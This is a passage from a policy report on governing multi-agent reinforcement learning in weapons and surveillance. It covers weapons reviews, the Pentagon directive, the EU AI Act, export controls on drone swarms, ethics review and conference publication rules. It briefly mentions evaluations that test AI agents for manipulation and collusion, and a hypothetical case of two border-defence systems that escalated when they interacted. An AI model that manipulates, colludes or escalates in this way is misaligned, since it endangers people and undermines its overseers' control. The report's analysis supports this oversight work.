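The landmine ban is a precedent for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated the ban separately, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Five European states have since left because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could create a strong norm, but at first it would probably bind few of the states with the most advanced drone swarms.

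### Legal reviews of new weapons

States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already have a binding duty to review many of these weapons. Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined, including Russia and China. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, although US policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

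The duty begins with the "study" of a weapon, earlier than almost any other rule on military AI applies. An air force laboratory that trains a swarm policy for armed drones should therefore involve its lawyers before it has a product. A university group that publishes a general algorithm has no such duty, because the article binds only states and covers only weapons.

States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish the results or even reveal that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many swarms have been reviewed. The article also does not define when a weapon counts as new. For example, a military might approve a drone that an operator flies, then install a learned policy that lets twenty of them coordinate. The airframe and explosive are the same, but the group can do things that no reviewer of the single drone considered. A careful reviewer would treat the swarm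 as a new means of warfare, but a hurried one could call the policy a software update and skip the review.

Procurement is a good time to catch problems with a swarm trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the military can still refuse to buy it. A notice from the UN's disarmament office for a briefing by the research institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which militaries specify how people will interact with a weapon and conduct legal reviews. The buyer could require the manufacturer to provide the reward function used in training and the results of tests on the whole swarm. If the contract doesn't include these, the lawyers will have to judge the swarm largely from the manufacturer's description.

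### The Pentagon's directive

US Directive 3000.09 is much more specific than Article 36. This internal Pentagon policy dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 and said in a notice that its core was unchanged (reproduced in ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

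Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt. The directive also requires realistic testing. Gallego (2026), a US senator, summarised its safeguards in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, writing that weapons should function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow people to terminate an engagement.

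The Pentagon's directive nearly closes the oversight gap at the integration and deployment stages for the US military. The approving officials must review the weapon and can demand test data from the developer. But the directive binds only the Pentagon, and a defence secretary can change it without Congress.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Gallego warned in his letter of the risks if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

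Several of the 2023 provisions resemble those that US diplomats helped remove from the UN text, according to the Washington Post investigation that Tan relays. The United States may accept such rules at home but refuse to make them international, or it may have been removing obstacles to a weaker directive. Human Rights Watch says the Pentagon's January memo apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That makes the second explanation more plausible, but only the new directive could confirm it.

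### Voluntary commitments on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It is broader than the CCW talks because it covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training for personnel and testing throughout a system's life. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

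A swarm policy would fall under these commitments, but the declaration has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. It helps mainly inside governments, where an official who wants more testing can point to a promise the state has made.

Support for the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits has fallen. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The third summit was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI's yearbook. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its agreement, Pathways to Action, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Neither the United States nor China was among them. Part of the drop may reflect the agreement's greater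 detail, since it was meant to put earlier principles into practice. Even so, the two countries with the largest military AI programmes have moved away from commitments that were not legally binding.

### Surveillance in the EU and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates surveillance mainly through rules on how AI systems use biometric data, such as people's faces or gait. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or an independent authority must approve it beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

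The Act does not ban identification from recordings, but it classes systems used for this as high-risk, for example when police film a protest with drones and run face recognition the next day. The developer must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, and police need authorisation when they use it to search for a suspect. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so the start date may have changed and is best checked in the amended text.

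These rules all concern recognition and largely leave out the coordination of cameras and drones. A team of drones that follows a marcher through a city without matching the marcher's face to a database does not identify anyone in the Act's sense. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their traits. That ban does not apply to the Málaga patrol planner, because it ranks places rather than people. General data-protection and police law still applies to both the drones and the planner.

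The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a police force and an intelligence service fly identical face-recognition drones over the same square, the police may need a judge's approval while the intelligence service can be exempt. A company that sells the system to both must comply for the police version. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on the purpose of each use, which people in the square have no way of knowing.

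The Act excludes systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also excludes testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and most free and open-source releases that are neither high-risk nor covered by a ban. QMIX and MAPPO would be outside the Act both as papers and as code. These exclusions are reasonable for algorithms that could route ambulances, but they mean that the Act first applies to a learned tracking policy when somebody tests it in real-world conditions or sells it.

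Britain has no equivalent statute. Police there use live face recognition under their general powers, together with data-protection, equality and human-rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face the force had probably scanned at a protest outside an arms fair. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to deploy the cameras. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

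Police in the EU must obtain approval before most real-time searches. In Britain, a senior officer can authorise a deployment, and a member of the public had to sue to establish that the rules were inadequate. However, British courts can consider the whole operation, including where police send their cameras, while the EU's ban depends on whether the software identifies somebody.

### Limits that suppliers set

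Companies can restrict what customers do with their AI, and a 2026 dispute over language models, rather than MARL, tested how well such limits hold against a government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel risk designation while that case continued.

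The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also bars national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. This ban is narrower than Anthropic's restriction, which would also have ruled out mass surveillance that the law allows.

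A supplier has this kind of leverage only while the customer depends on it for access. A military that trains its own swarm with the public MAPPO code needs nothing further from the researchers who wrote it, and they have no contract to enforce or account to close.

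## Review and export control of research before it spreads

A university can't recall an algorithm from everyone who has downloaded it, so controls on MARL research have to apply before publication, or to the parts that researchers don't publish. Export control carries criminal penalties but deliberately exempts most published research. Universities and funders can step in earlier, while a project is still easy to change, but their ethics boards mostly look at risks to experiment participants.

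### How export control works

The American rules are worth following in detail because they name swarming explicitly. An exporter has to answer four questions:

1. Which list covers the item? The State Department controls military items on the US Munitions List, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls most other items, including dual-use ones, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
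2. Is it hardware, software or information? The rules cover all three. In eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, the term includes information required to design or modify a military item, and software directly related to one. For a learned swarm, that could cover the reward function and the trained policy.
3. Does an exclusion apply? Both sets of rules exclude public information and the results of fundamental research.
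4. Who will receive it? Sending code abroad is an export. Giving controlled data to a foreign national inside the United States can also count, as a "deemed export", according to AUECO, an association of university export-control officers. A professor who shares controlled code with a foreign student at the next desk may therefore need a licence.

Violations can bring fines of up to $300,000 each and, if wilful, up to 20 years in prison, as Sahoo and colleagues note.

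Commerce's export-control entry for civilian drones covers those designed to fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also handle gusts of 25 knots. In January 2026 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for exporting drones in the shorter-endurance class to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries (Federal Register, 2026). It expects about 30 fewer licence applications a year.

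The entry does not mention coordination, so twenty drones that have learned to work together count as twenty separate drones unless their controller is on the Munitions List. For some military buyers, however, a Commerce rule also puts these drones, with related software and technology, under the licence requirements for military end users, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a law firm note.

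### The entry on swarming

Category VIII(h)(12) of the Munitions List covers flight-control and vehicle-management systems for drones "with swarming capability". In the July 2026 text on eCFR, this means the drones operate without human input and interact with each other to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, to coordinate targeting.

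The entry covers drones based on what they can do, whether they learned to do it or follow written rules, and it does not require a military purpose. Rescue drones that keep formation, avoid each other and change course when a building collapses could meet the definition, if "operational/threat" means "operational or threat".

The last clause is also ambiguous, because coordinated targeting could either replace only the requirement to adapt or be enough on its own. The jets in Li and colleagues' air-combat simulation observe nothing about their teammates, so they could hardly keep a formation. If an American laboratory put such a policy into real armed drones, the controller would clearly be covered only on the second reading, although it is much closer to a weapon than the rescue team's controller.

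The Federal Register's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) records one commenter's request to exclude commercial collision-avoidance systems from the entry on drone swarms. The State Department refused because the entry, as then worded, also required the drones to "stay together", and nobody had given an example of a commercial system that could do both. That reasoning weakens as civilian swarms improve. It also puts the burden on companies and laboratories to notice the entry and provide examples.

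A swarm controller stays on the Munitions List even when it is installed in a civilian drone. The State Department lets Commerce license some listed parts, such as certain arresting gear, once they are built into aircraft whose exports Commerce controls, but swarm controllers are not among them.

In the same 2016 revision, the State Department dropped a separate paragraph on software after a commenter pointed out that the technical-data rules already covered algorithms and software. The code inside a listed controller is therefore controlled even though the entry names only systems.

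Another part of the list covers software that can simulate battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons. A simulator with accurate models of a particular missile might well qualify, though a StarCraft map is very unlikely to. Such simulators are probably a better target for export control than coordination algorithms. In the Brazilian air-combat project, the learning software was free and standard, but the simulator was scarce.

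### What publication exempts

Commerce's export controls don't cover software or technology once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *Published*). ITAR similarly excludes information in the public domain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* lists libraries, bookshops, patents and open conferences in the United States among the ways information enters the public domain.

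Both sets of rules also exempt fundamental research, which includes applied research if the results are ordinarily published and shared. ITAR limits this exemption to research at accredited universities in the United States. The Commerce definition that Oklahoma State University reproduces has no such limit, so a company laboratory that publishes freely could qualify.

A contract can end a project's protection as fundamental research. Under ITAR, this happens if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the project and imposes specific controls on who may see the results. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff about requirements for sponsor approval of publications and limits on who may take part, but adds that not every sponsor review removes the protection.

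The fundamental research exclusion covers only results. The University of Mississippi gives the example of a researcher who is free to publish everything but still needs a licence to send controlled equipment to a foreign collaborator. The exclusion also doesn't cover training foreign nationals to use a military item.

These exemptions apply to open research regardless of how dangerous it is. There are good reasons for this. Many laboratories include foreign students, and requiring a licence for every conversation with them would slow all research, including work on traffic lights and disaster relief. A government also gains little by controlling information that its adversaries can already read. But the second reason doesn't apply to unpublished papers, and controls could have the most effect before publication.

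### Three cases

A university group can post a general coordination algorithm such as QMIX on a public repository without an export licence, because the code has no flight controls or combat reward and anyone may copy it. This is probably the right result for QMIX, since it adds little for someone who could use MAPPO instead. But no official has to judge how much a method adds, and the same exemption could apply to a far more specific method from a university.

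In the second case, a defence contractor downloads the algorithm, adds a reward for coordinated attacks, trains a policy and installs it in a fleet of drones. The original algorithm stays public, but the controller falls under the swarming entry, and the trained policy and reward become technical data. The contractor needs authorisation before sharing that data with a foreign engineer or selling the system to an ally. Unlike reviewers of the original paper, licensing officials can find out who the recipient is and what the drones are for.

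Export controls don't cover domestic sales, so the contractor needs no export licence to sell the same swarm to the Pentagon or an American police force. The control list's entry on swarming also sets no standard for testing or human control. An export licence therefore shows that officials accepted the buyer, but it is poor evidence that the swarm is safe.

A joint university project is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an American and a European group develop search drones that fly in formation and adapt to damaged streets, and intend to publish everything. Results produced on the American campus probably count as fundamental research, but work on the European campus may not, because ITAR's definition refers to universities in the United States and AUECO lists research abroad as a limit on the exemption. Shipping a prototype controller to Europe could need a licence even if publishing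 the paper about it doesn't. If a sponsor asks to approve each publication, foreign students on the American campus may also lose access to the code.

Before they start, the groups would need to work out which parts count as a swarm controller, where each group will build them, who will see unpublished code and what the sponsor may withhold. A university export-control office can answer most of these questions. The law requires it to prevent unlicensed transfers, but not to ask whether the drones might later follow domestic protesters.

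### Europe, China and the Wassenaar list

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common export control lists and apply them through their own laws. According to CFG, the lists cover software used specifically to develop weapon systems but exclude software generally available to the public. EU law does the same. China's catalogue of restricted technologies also includes software for weapon development. When CFG reviewed these regimes in 2024, none of the main multilateral regimes explicitly classified advanced AI models as dual-use.

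The EU's exemption for research is narrower than the American one. It covers only basic scientific research, not work directed mainly at a practical aim, so an applied project on search drones could be exempt in Boston but not in Delft. But the EU has no general counterpart to the American rule on deemed exports, so a foreign student who might need a licence to read controlled code in a Boston laboratory usually would not need one in Delft.

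All these systems are best at controlling finished items with known recipients, so they are less effective for general algorithms in public repositories, which are unfinished and have no specific recipient.

### The life-science model

In biology, review starts with the research itself. From 2012 the US government turned the idea of "dual-use research of concern" into rules for work it funds. Under its 2014 policy for institutions, a project needed review if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. A committee at the institution then judged whether someone could directly misapply the results. If so, the institution and the funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could change the experiments, the security or how the researchers communicated the findings.

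A broader policy was due to replace these rules on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for some dangerous experiments on pathogens and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy. The office missed the deadline. A laboratory should check its funder's current notices before relying on either version.

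The two-part filter is the feature most useful to other fields. Most biologists never work with a listed pathogen, so they can tell in minutes that the review doesn't apply to them, and committees spend their time on the few projects that remain.

A trigger list for MARL could copy this by requiring both a sensitive setting and a worrying result. Settings might include simulators of real weapons, data on identifiable people and experiments that try to steer human choices. Results might include:

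- coordinated attacks on targets;
- following people who haven't agreed to it, especially from one camera or drone to the next;
- steering people or other learning systems without their knowledge;
- transfer of any of these abilities from simulation to real machines.

Liu and colleagues' air-combat work would trigger a review, unlike QMIX. The experiments in which a trained adversary steered people's choices would also trigger one, although a reviewer might clear them quickly because the stakes were low.

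The list would fail most often when researchers describe their work abstractly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe robots that surround unspecified "targets". A filter based on personal data would miss Lee and colleagues' simulation because the people in it are invented. A list broad enough to cover both would also cover research on tracking wildlife and searching for lost hikers.

Unlike a pathogen, a team of MARL agents can also change after review, because a later user can give it a new reward in an afternoon. Reviewers would have to judge how easily someone could use such a change to cause harm, without knowing who will try.

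Numerical thresholds would make the list clearer, but good ones are hard to find. When the State Department added large underwater drones to the Munitions List in 2025, it chose 3,000 pounds as the minimum weight that would allow significant weaponisation, and combined it with limits on how long or how far the vehicle could operate alone (Department of State, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025). The apparent equivalent for MARL is team size, but a limit of 20 robots in training would have missed the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with at most 15 robots and then ran with 77.

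The underwater rule also affected civilian work, even though its threshold was measurable. Commenters said that oceanographers and energy companies used some of the listed vehicles. The department kept those vehicles on the list because a buyer could easily turn them into weapons, but it created a licence exemption for some scientific and commercial uses. A MARL list would probably need similar exemptions, and someone would have to check that users didn't abuse them.

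False alarms could easily outnumber the projects that matter. Imagine 1,000 MARL projects a year, of which 20 deserve close review. A list that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would send

$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 980 = 16 + 98 = 114$$

projects to committees. Only 14% of the reviews would concern the intended cases, and four serious projects would still get through. The numbers are invented, but a pilot on past papers could supply real ones at little cost.

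### Why ethics boards miss later harm

Universities already have boards that can stop research, known in the United States as institutional review boards. They were created in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades. Sahoo and colleagues consider the boards successful because they review studies in advance and their decisions are binding. However, the boards protect the people in a study and have no authority over how others later use the findings.

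US federal rules on human-subjects research deliberately exclude the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from the risks that review boards consider. A board reviewing the experiments on steering human choices would examine consent, deception and harm to participants, but not whether a political campaign could use the method. Lee and colleagues' simulation involved no human subjects, so an ordinary board would have nothing to review.

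Stanford University has tried to cover this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and society review*. Applicants to an AI grant programme write a short statement on the risks their project poses to society, including to particular groups, and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may discuss it with the researchers and ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the applicants have completed the process.

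In the first year's evaluation, which had a small sample, every researcher who responded was willing to go through the process again, and 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) felt it had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often, which is good evidence that a general panel can notice it. The evaluation is weaker evidence about whether the process reduces harm, because it relied on what researchers reported about their own projects and couldn't show whether the work was later misused less.

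A MARL project would benefit from review at the proposal stage, when changes are easy to make. A panel could ask a team working on search drones to test with consenting volunteers, or to publish the algorithm without a policy already trained to follow people. But the panel would be judging an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, and it would need to review the project again if the team later changed the reward or found a military partner. Projects that don't seek money from a participating programme would not be reviewed at all.

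Other funders could adopt the same condition without new legislation. The main burden on civilian work would be the time it takes applicants and panel members, plus some delay before grants start. Funders could limit this by giving most projects a short written review and discussing only the few with specific risks. The condition would be awkward for a defence funder, however, because it may be funding the work for its military application.

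### Two proposals for multi-agent AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers test AI systems mostly in isolation, even though the systems will increasingly interact. It calls for better documentation and for evaluating groups of agents, including testing for dangerous abilities such as manipulation and collusion. Sahoo and colleagues want universities and other institutions to have a binding veto over harmful transfers.

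| Proposal | Who would act | On what information | Main cost to civilian work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent evaluations** | Developers and outside testers | Trained agents, run together | Computing time and access to other developers' systems |
| **Documentation** | Developers, who pass it on to users | Rewards, training conditions and test results | Staff time and some loss of trade secrets |
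| **Institutional veto** | A committee at the university or funder | Contracts, funding sources and intended uses | Delays, lost licensing income and monitoring |

Evaluations would help most at the integration stage, when a company has a trained policy to test. Testing the two border-defence systems together could have revealed that they escalated when they interacted, even though each had passed its own tests. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly, and ten systems can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Military developers are also unlikely to lend their systems to a rival. A university that releases only an algorithm has no trained policy to test, so evaluators would first have to choose a reward and train a policy.

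Documentation is cheaper, and developers could supply it with the product. A useful record for a police force buying crowd-monitoring drones would include the reward function, the situations used in training, the team sizes tested and the known failures. This would give the buyer information it now often lacks, but would not oblige it to act on that information. A careful record could also help someone with bad intentions choose a trained policy that suits their purpose, so developers might have to give the most sensitive test results only to regulators and buyers.

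The veto proposal gives somebody the power to stop a project. In one of Sahoo and colleagues' examples, a committee may act if research applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and also has a specific military connection, such as defence funding, an approach from a defence organisation or a publication that explicitly discusses weapons. General work on autonomous systems is exempt unless there is evidence of a weapons application. The committee has 30 days to decide, and its decisions are public. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year.

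These limits would exempt QMIX and most civilian research, but they would also leave much of the risk from public code unaddressed. A committee could stop its university from helping a defence company adapt an algorithm, but it couldn't stop the company from downloading the published version. Sahoo and colleagues accept that repositories cannot prevent people from copying and redistributing code. The veto is therefore most useful for what a company can't download, such as unpublished data, a private simulator or the researchers' help.

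Sahoo and colleagues also argue that voluntary restraint fails because less careful competitors win the funding. In their model, a laboratory chooses a level of restraint $r$ between 0 and 1, while its competitors average $\bar{r}$. With the default values, its payoff is

$$U = 0.8(1-r)\bar{r} + 0.3r - 0.6r^2.$$

The first term is the advantage gained by showing less restraint than others, the second is the benefit to the laboratory's reputation, and the third is the laboratory's loss from restraint. The best choice is $r = (0.3 - 0.8\bar{r})/1.2$, and if every laboratory reasons this way, they all settle at 0.15. Without the competition term, they would still choose only 0.25. Most of the missing restraint in the model therefore comes from the assumed loss, which a veto wouldn't remove. The model also assumes that a veto produces whatever level of restraint the rules require, so it isn't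 evidence that vetoes work.

Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to military AI to lead, but their example of the proposed committee gives community representatives only two of eight seats. A veto needs five votes, so the other six members could impose or block a veto without them. More seats would fix this, but the university would still have to decide who represents people in a distant war zone. A government or the university's leadership could also take control of the committee and use it to block embarrassing research, which is why the limits on its scope and the right of appeal matter.

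A veto could also conflict with export law. Sahoo and colleagues say it should apply to transfer and deployment and leave publication free, but one of their sample grant conditions requires committee review before publication. If the committee could hold a paper back, that might count as the university accepting a restriction on publishing, and the project could lose its status as fundamental research. For work on a listed swarm controller, the laboratory might then need licences for its own foreign students. Code in a repository that let only approved users download and share it could also fall outside Commerce's definition of "published". Universities can reduce these risks by limiting the veto to contracts, licences and partnerships, and by having their export-control office check the wording before the committee starts work.

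## What publication rules require and what authors disclose

Most new MARL methods become public as papers, and several large machine-learning conferences ask authors to consider what harm their work could do. Conference reviewers read the whole method, which export-control officials and university ethics boards rarely do. But by the time reviewers see it, the researchers have written the code and often posted the paper online. The conferences' guidance also excuses inventors of general algorithms from discussing most later uses.

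### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist that covers harm to society among other topics. NeurIPS (2021) developed the checklist with dozens of researchers and drew on existing material, including a reproducibility checklist and templates for documenting datasets and models.

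The 2020 statements are a useful record because every author had to respond. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and compared them by author location, employer type and subject. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read a sample of the statements, which covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and varied in how specific and certain they were.

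In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, David Liu and colleagues (2022) analysed 231 impact statements and all the public ethics reviews from 2021, when writing a statement was optional. Authors differed in whether they presented themselves as able to prevent harm and in whom they held responsible for preventing it. Since these authors chose to write a statement, they were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not.

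All three studies examine what authors wrote, so they can show whether researchers publicly discuss harm, but not whether anyone changed a project as a result or whether misuse became less common.

### What the conferences ask for now

Three general machine-learning conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), have overlapping rules but differ on what authors have to write.

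| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors must provide** | A completed checklist | An impact statement, which can be a stock text | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics |
| **Authors may add** | A section on broader impacts | A fuller discussion | An ethics statement of up to one page |
| **Rule on weapons or intended harm** | No research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal | Authors should discuss the risks of weapons applications | Those responsible must ensure that intended harm is ethically justified |
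| **Who can refuse a paper on ethical grounds** | The program chairs | The program chairs | The conference, at any point |

Under its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors should consider negative impacts but may choose where to discuss them. Discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit, so a paragraph about misuse there leaves less space for results.

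ICML leaves the impact statement out of the page count, so it takes no space from the rest of the paper. But ICML also provides a two-sentence statement that authors can copy when the consequences of their work are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. Authors who use it say that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns them that this statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper.

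ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI tools, but it only recommends an ethics statement, and only where authors think their paper raises questions under its code of ethics. Authors can therefore leave out a possible use of their work in surveillance.

The main conference for multi-agent research is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). Its *reviewer guidelines* for 2027 list excess length, thin technical content and improper use of language models among the grounds for rejection. These concern the paper itself, not what others might do with the method. Its *SUBMISSION INSTRUCTIONS* for 2026 include a research area on norms and ethics, which accommodates papers on the subject but does not require authors in other areas to address it.

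The NeurIPS code of ethics also covers surveillance and deception. Under the code, researchers should consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and they should not use surveillance to predict traits such as race or to endanger anyone's well-being. The provision on data would not have affected Lee and colleagues, whose robots tracked only invented people. Another provision strongly discourages any work that "could be used" to deny people rights such as privacy. Read literally, this covers nearly every method for steering a camera, so reviewers have to decide how likely such a use must be for the provision to apply.

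### One air-combat paper at three conferences

Suppose a group submits a paper like Liu and colleagues' DRG-MAPPO, in which simulated jets earn rewards for kills and victories.

NeurIPS reviewers would have to decide what the paper's primary goal is. The authors could say it is to improve cooperation between agents, with air combat as the test case, and the formal model would support this because it fits rescue drones equally well. A reviewer could answer that the authors chose to reward agents for kills and measured success in battles won. The NeurIPS code provides no test for choosing between these readings, so the decision depends largely on how the authors write their introduction.

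ICML's *Research Ethics* gives weapons as an example of an application directly connected to human rights. Papers on such applications should thoughtfully discuss the risks and, where appropriate, suggest ways to reduce them. The air-combat group could probably meet this standard with a few good paragraphs. The group might explain, for instance, that the simulation contains no civilian aircraft and that the policy has never learned to avoid one.

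The ICLR code of ethics requires those responsible for a system to ensure that any harm it is meant to cause is ethically justified. Authors might appeal to national defence, but the code does not specify what counts as sufficient justification.

The same paper could therefore be unacceptable at one conference and need only a better discussion at another. Its authors can choose between them, or send it to a journal or defence conference with different rules. A funding declaration like the one in Liu and colleagues' paper helps readers judge who supported the work, but not who might use it.

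### What happens after a flag

At NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them can flag a submission for ethics review. An ethics committee then comments on it. At NeurIPS, the authors can read and reply to these comments, and the ordinary reviewers take them into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper at either conference, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, however good the science is.

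NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publication. Penalties for violating its code include revoking the paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions. ICLR can refuse any work that violates its code and encourages reviewers to raise possible violations.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem. Imagine that a paper describes its targets abstractly, and that each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of recognising a surveillance use. The chance that at least one of them does is

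$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271,$$

so the paper would pass without a flag almost three times in four. The numbers are invented, but reviewers' expertise is a real constraint. Someone who can find an error in a convergence proof may know little about policing. ICML partly allows for this by letting the reviewer who flags a paper specify what expertise the ethics reviewer should have, but that helps only after the flag.

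Reviewers also judge papers without knowing who wrote them, which protects unknown authors from prejudice but hides military connections. NeurIPS authors omit acknowledgements when they submit, and add a funding statement only to the final version of an accepted paper. That statement must list outside support for the work over the previous 36 months, including grants, computing hardware and donations. Defence funding does not violate the code, but knowing about it before the decision could help a reviewer judge whether the "targets" in a drone paper are hikers or soldiers.

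Rejecting a paper denies its authors recognition and may discourage others from similar work, but it does little to keep the method from spreading, because people can usually still read the paper online. NeurIPS and ICML let authors post papers online before and during review. ICLR makes all submissions public, including rejected ones, and keeps papers online if their authors withdraw them after the deadline.

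This openness does make the review process easier to study. For accepted papers, ICML publishes the original submission, the final version, the reviews and the discussion. A researcher could compare the two impact statements for every accepted MARL paper and see whether reviewers' questions led authors to name new harms. This would be better evidence than the final statements alone because it would show what changed during review.

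Both NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors who are open about negative impacts. ICML also asks for "no unaddressed ethical considerations" in papers that receive its two highest recommendations. An author who discusses a serious harm should therefore do better than one who hides it, if reviewers would have noticed the harm anyway. If they would not have, the author may still think it safer not to mention it.

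### The exemption for generic algorithms

In its 2022 checklist guidelines, NeurIPS expected many papers to be foundational and not tied to a particular application. It said such work can still affect society and that authors should point out any "direct path" to a negative application. For example, researchers who improve the quality of image or video generators might mention deepfakes, but those who invent a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help somebody train a deepfake generator faster.

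ICML's current rules make a similar allowance. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

Most MARL method papers are exempt. They typically propose a new way to divide a shared reward or stabilise training, then test it on StarCraft battles or simulated football. These methods are far enough removed from following or attacking people that the QMIX paper could truthfully have described a weapons application as remote.

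The exemption also prevents a lot of useless writing. If every paper had to list every possible use of an algorithm, most would contain the same paragraph about weapons and surveillance. Reviewers would learn to skip it, which would make a paper with a specific danger harder to find.

Its weakness is that the length of the path poorly measures what a method contributes. A generic training algorithm can improve almost any neural network. A method that keeps a team of machines working after they lose contact is also general, but its authors could name both rescue work and war as uses with little speculation.

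Many authors also say that MARL matters for drones, vehicles or rescue work, then describe the same method as too abstract to have harmful uses. A fair rule would apply the same standard to benefits and harms. If an introduction cites drone swarms as a reason to fund the research, the impact statement should cover how drone swarms can harm people. A paper that claims only a faster proof or a better score on a toy problem could still use the stock text.

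The survey by Kaffee and colleagues suggests that researchers see general methods as safer than applications, but not as harmless. On a scale where 5 means very vulnerable to misuse, respondents who worked on machine-learning methods for language rated their tasks 3.2 on average, while those who worked on applications rated theirs 4.3. Among the areas with enough answers to report, methods research was the only one where military use appeared among the main harms. The 48 complete responses were divided among many areas, so each average comes from very few people.

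### What MARL authors write

The five papers in the following table illustrate how differently MARL authors respond to questions about misuse. They are not a random sample.

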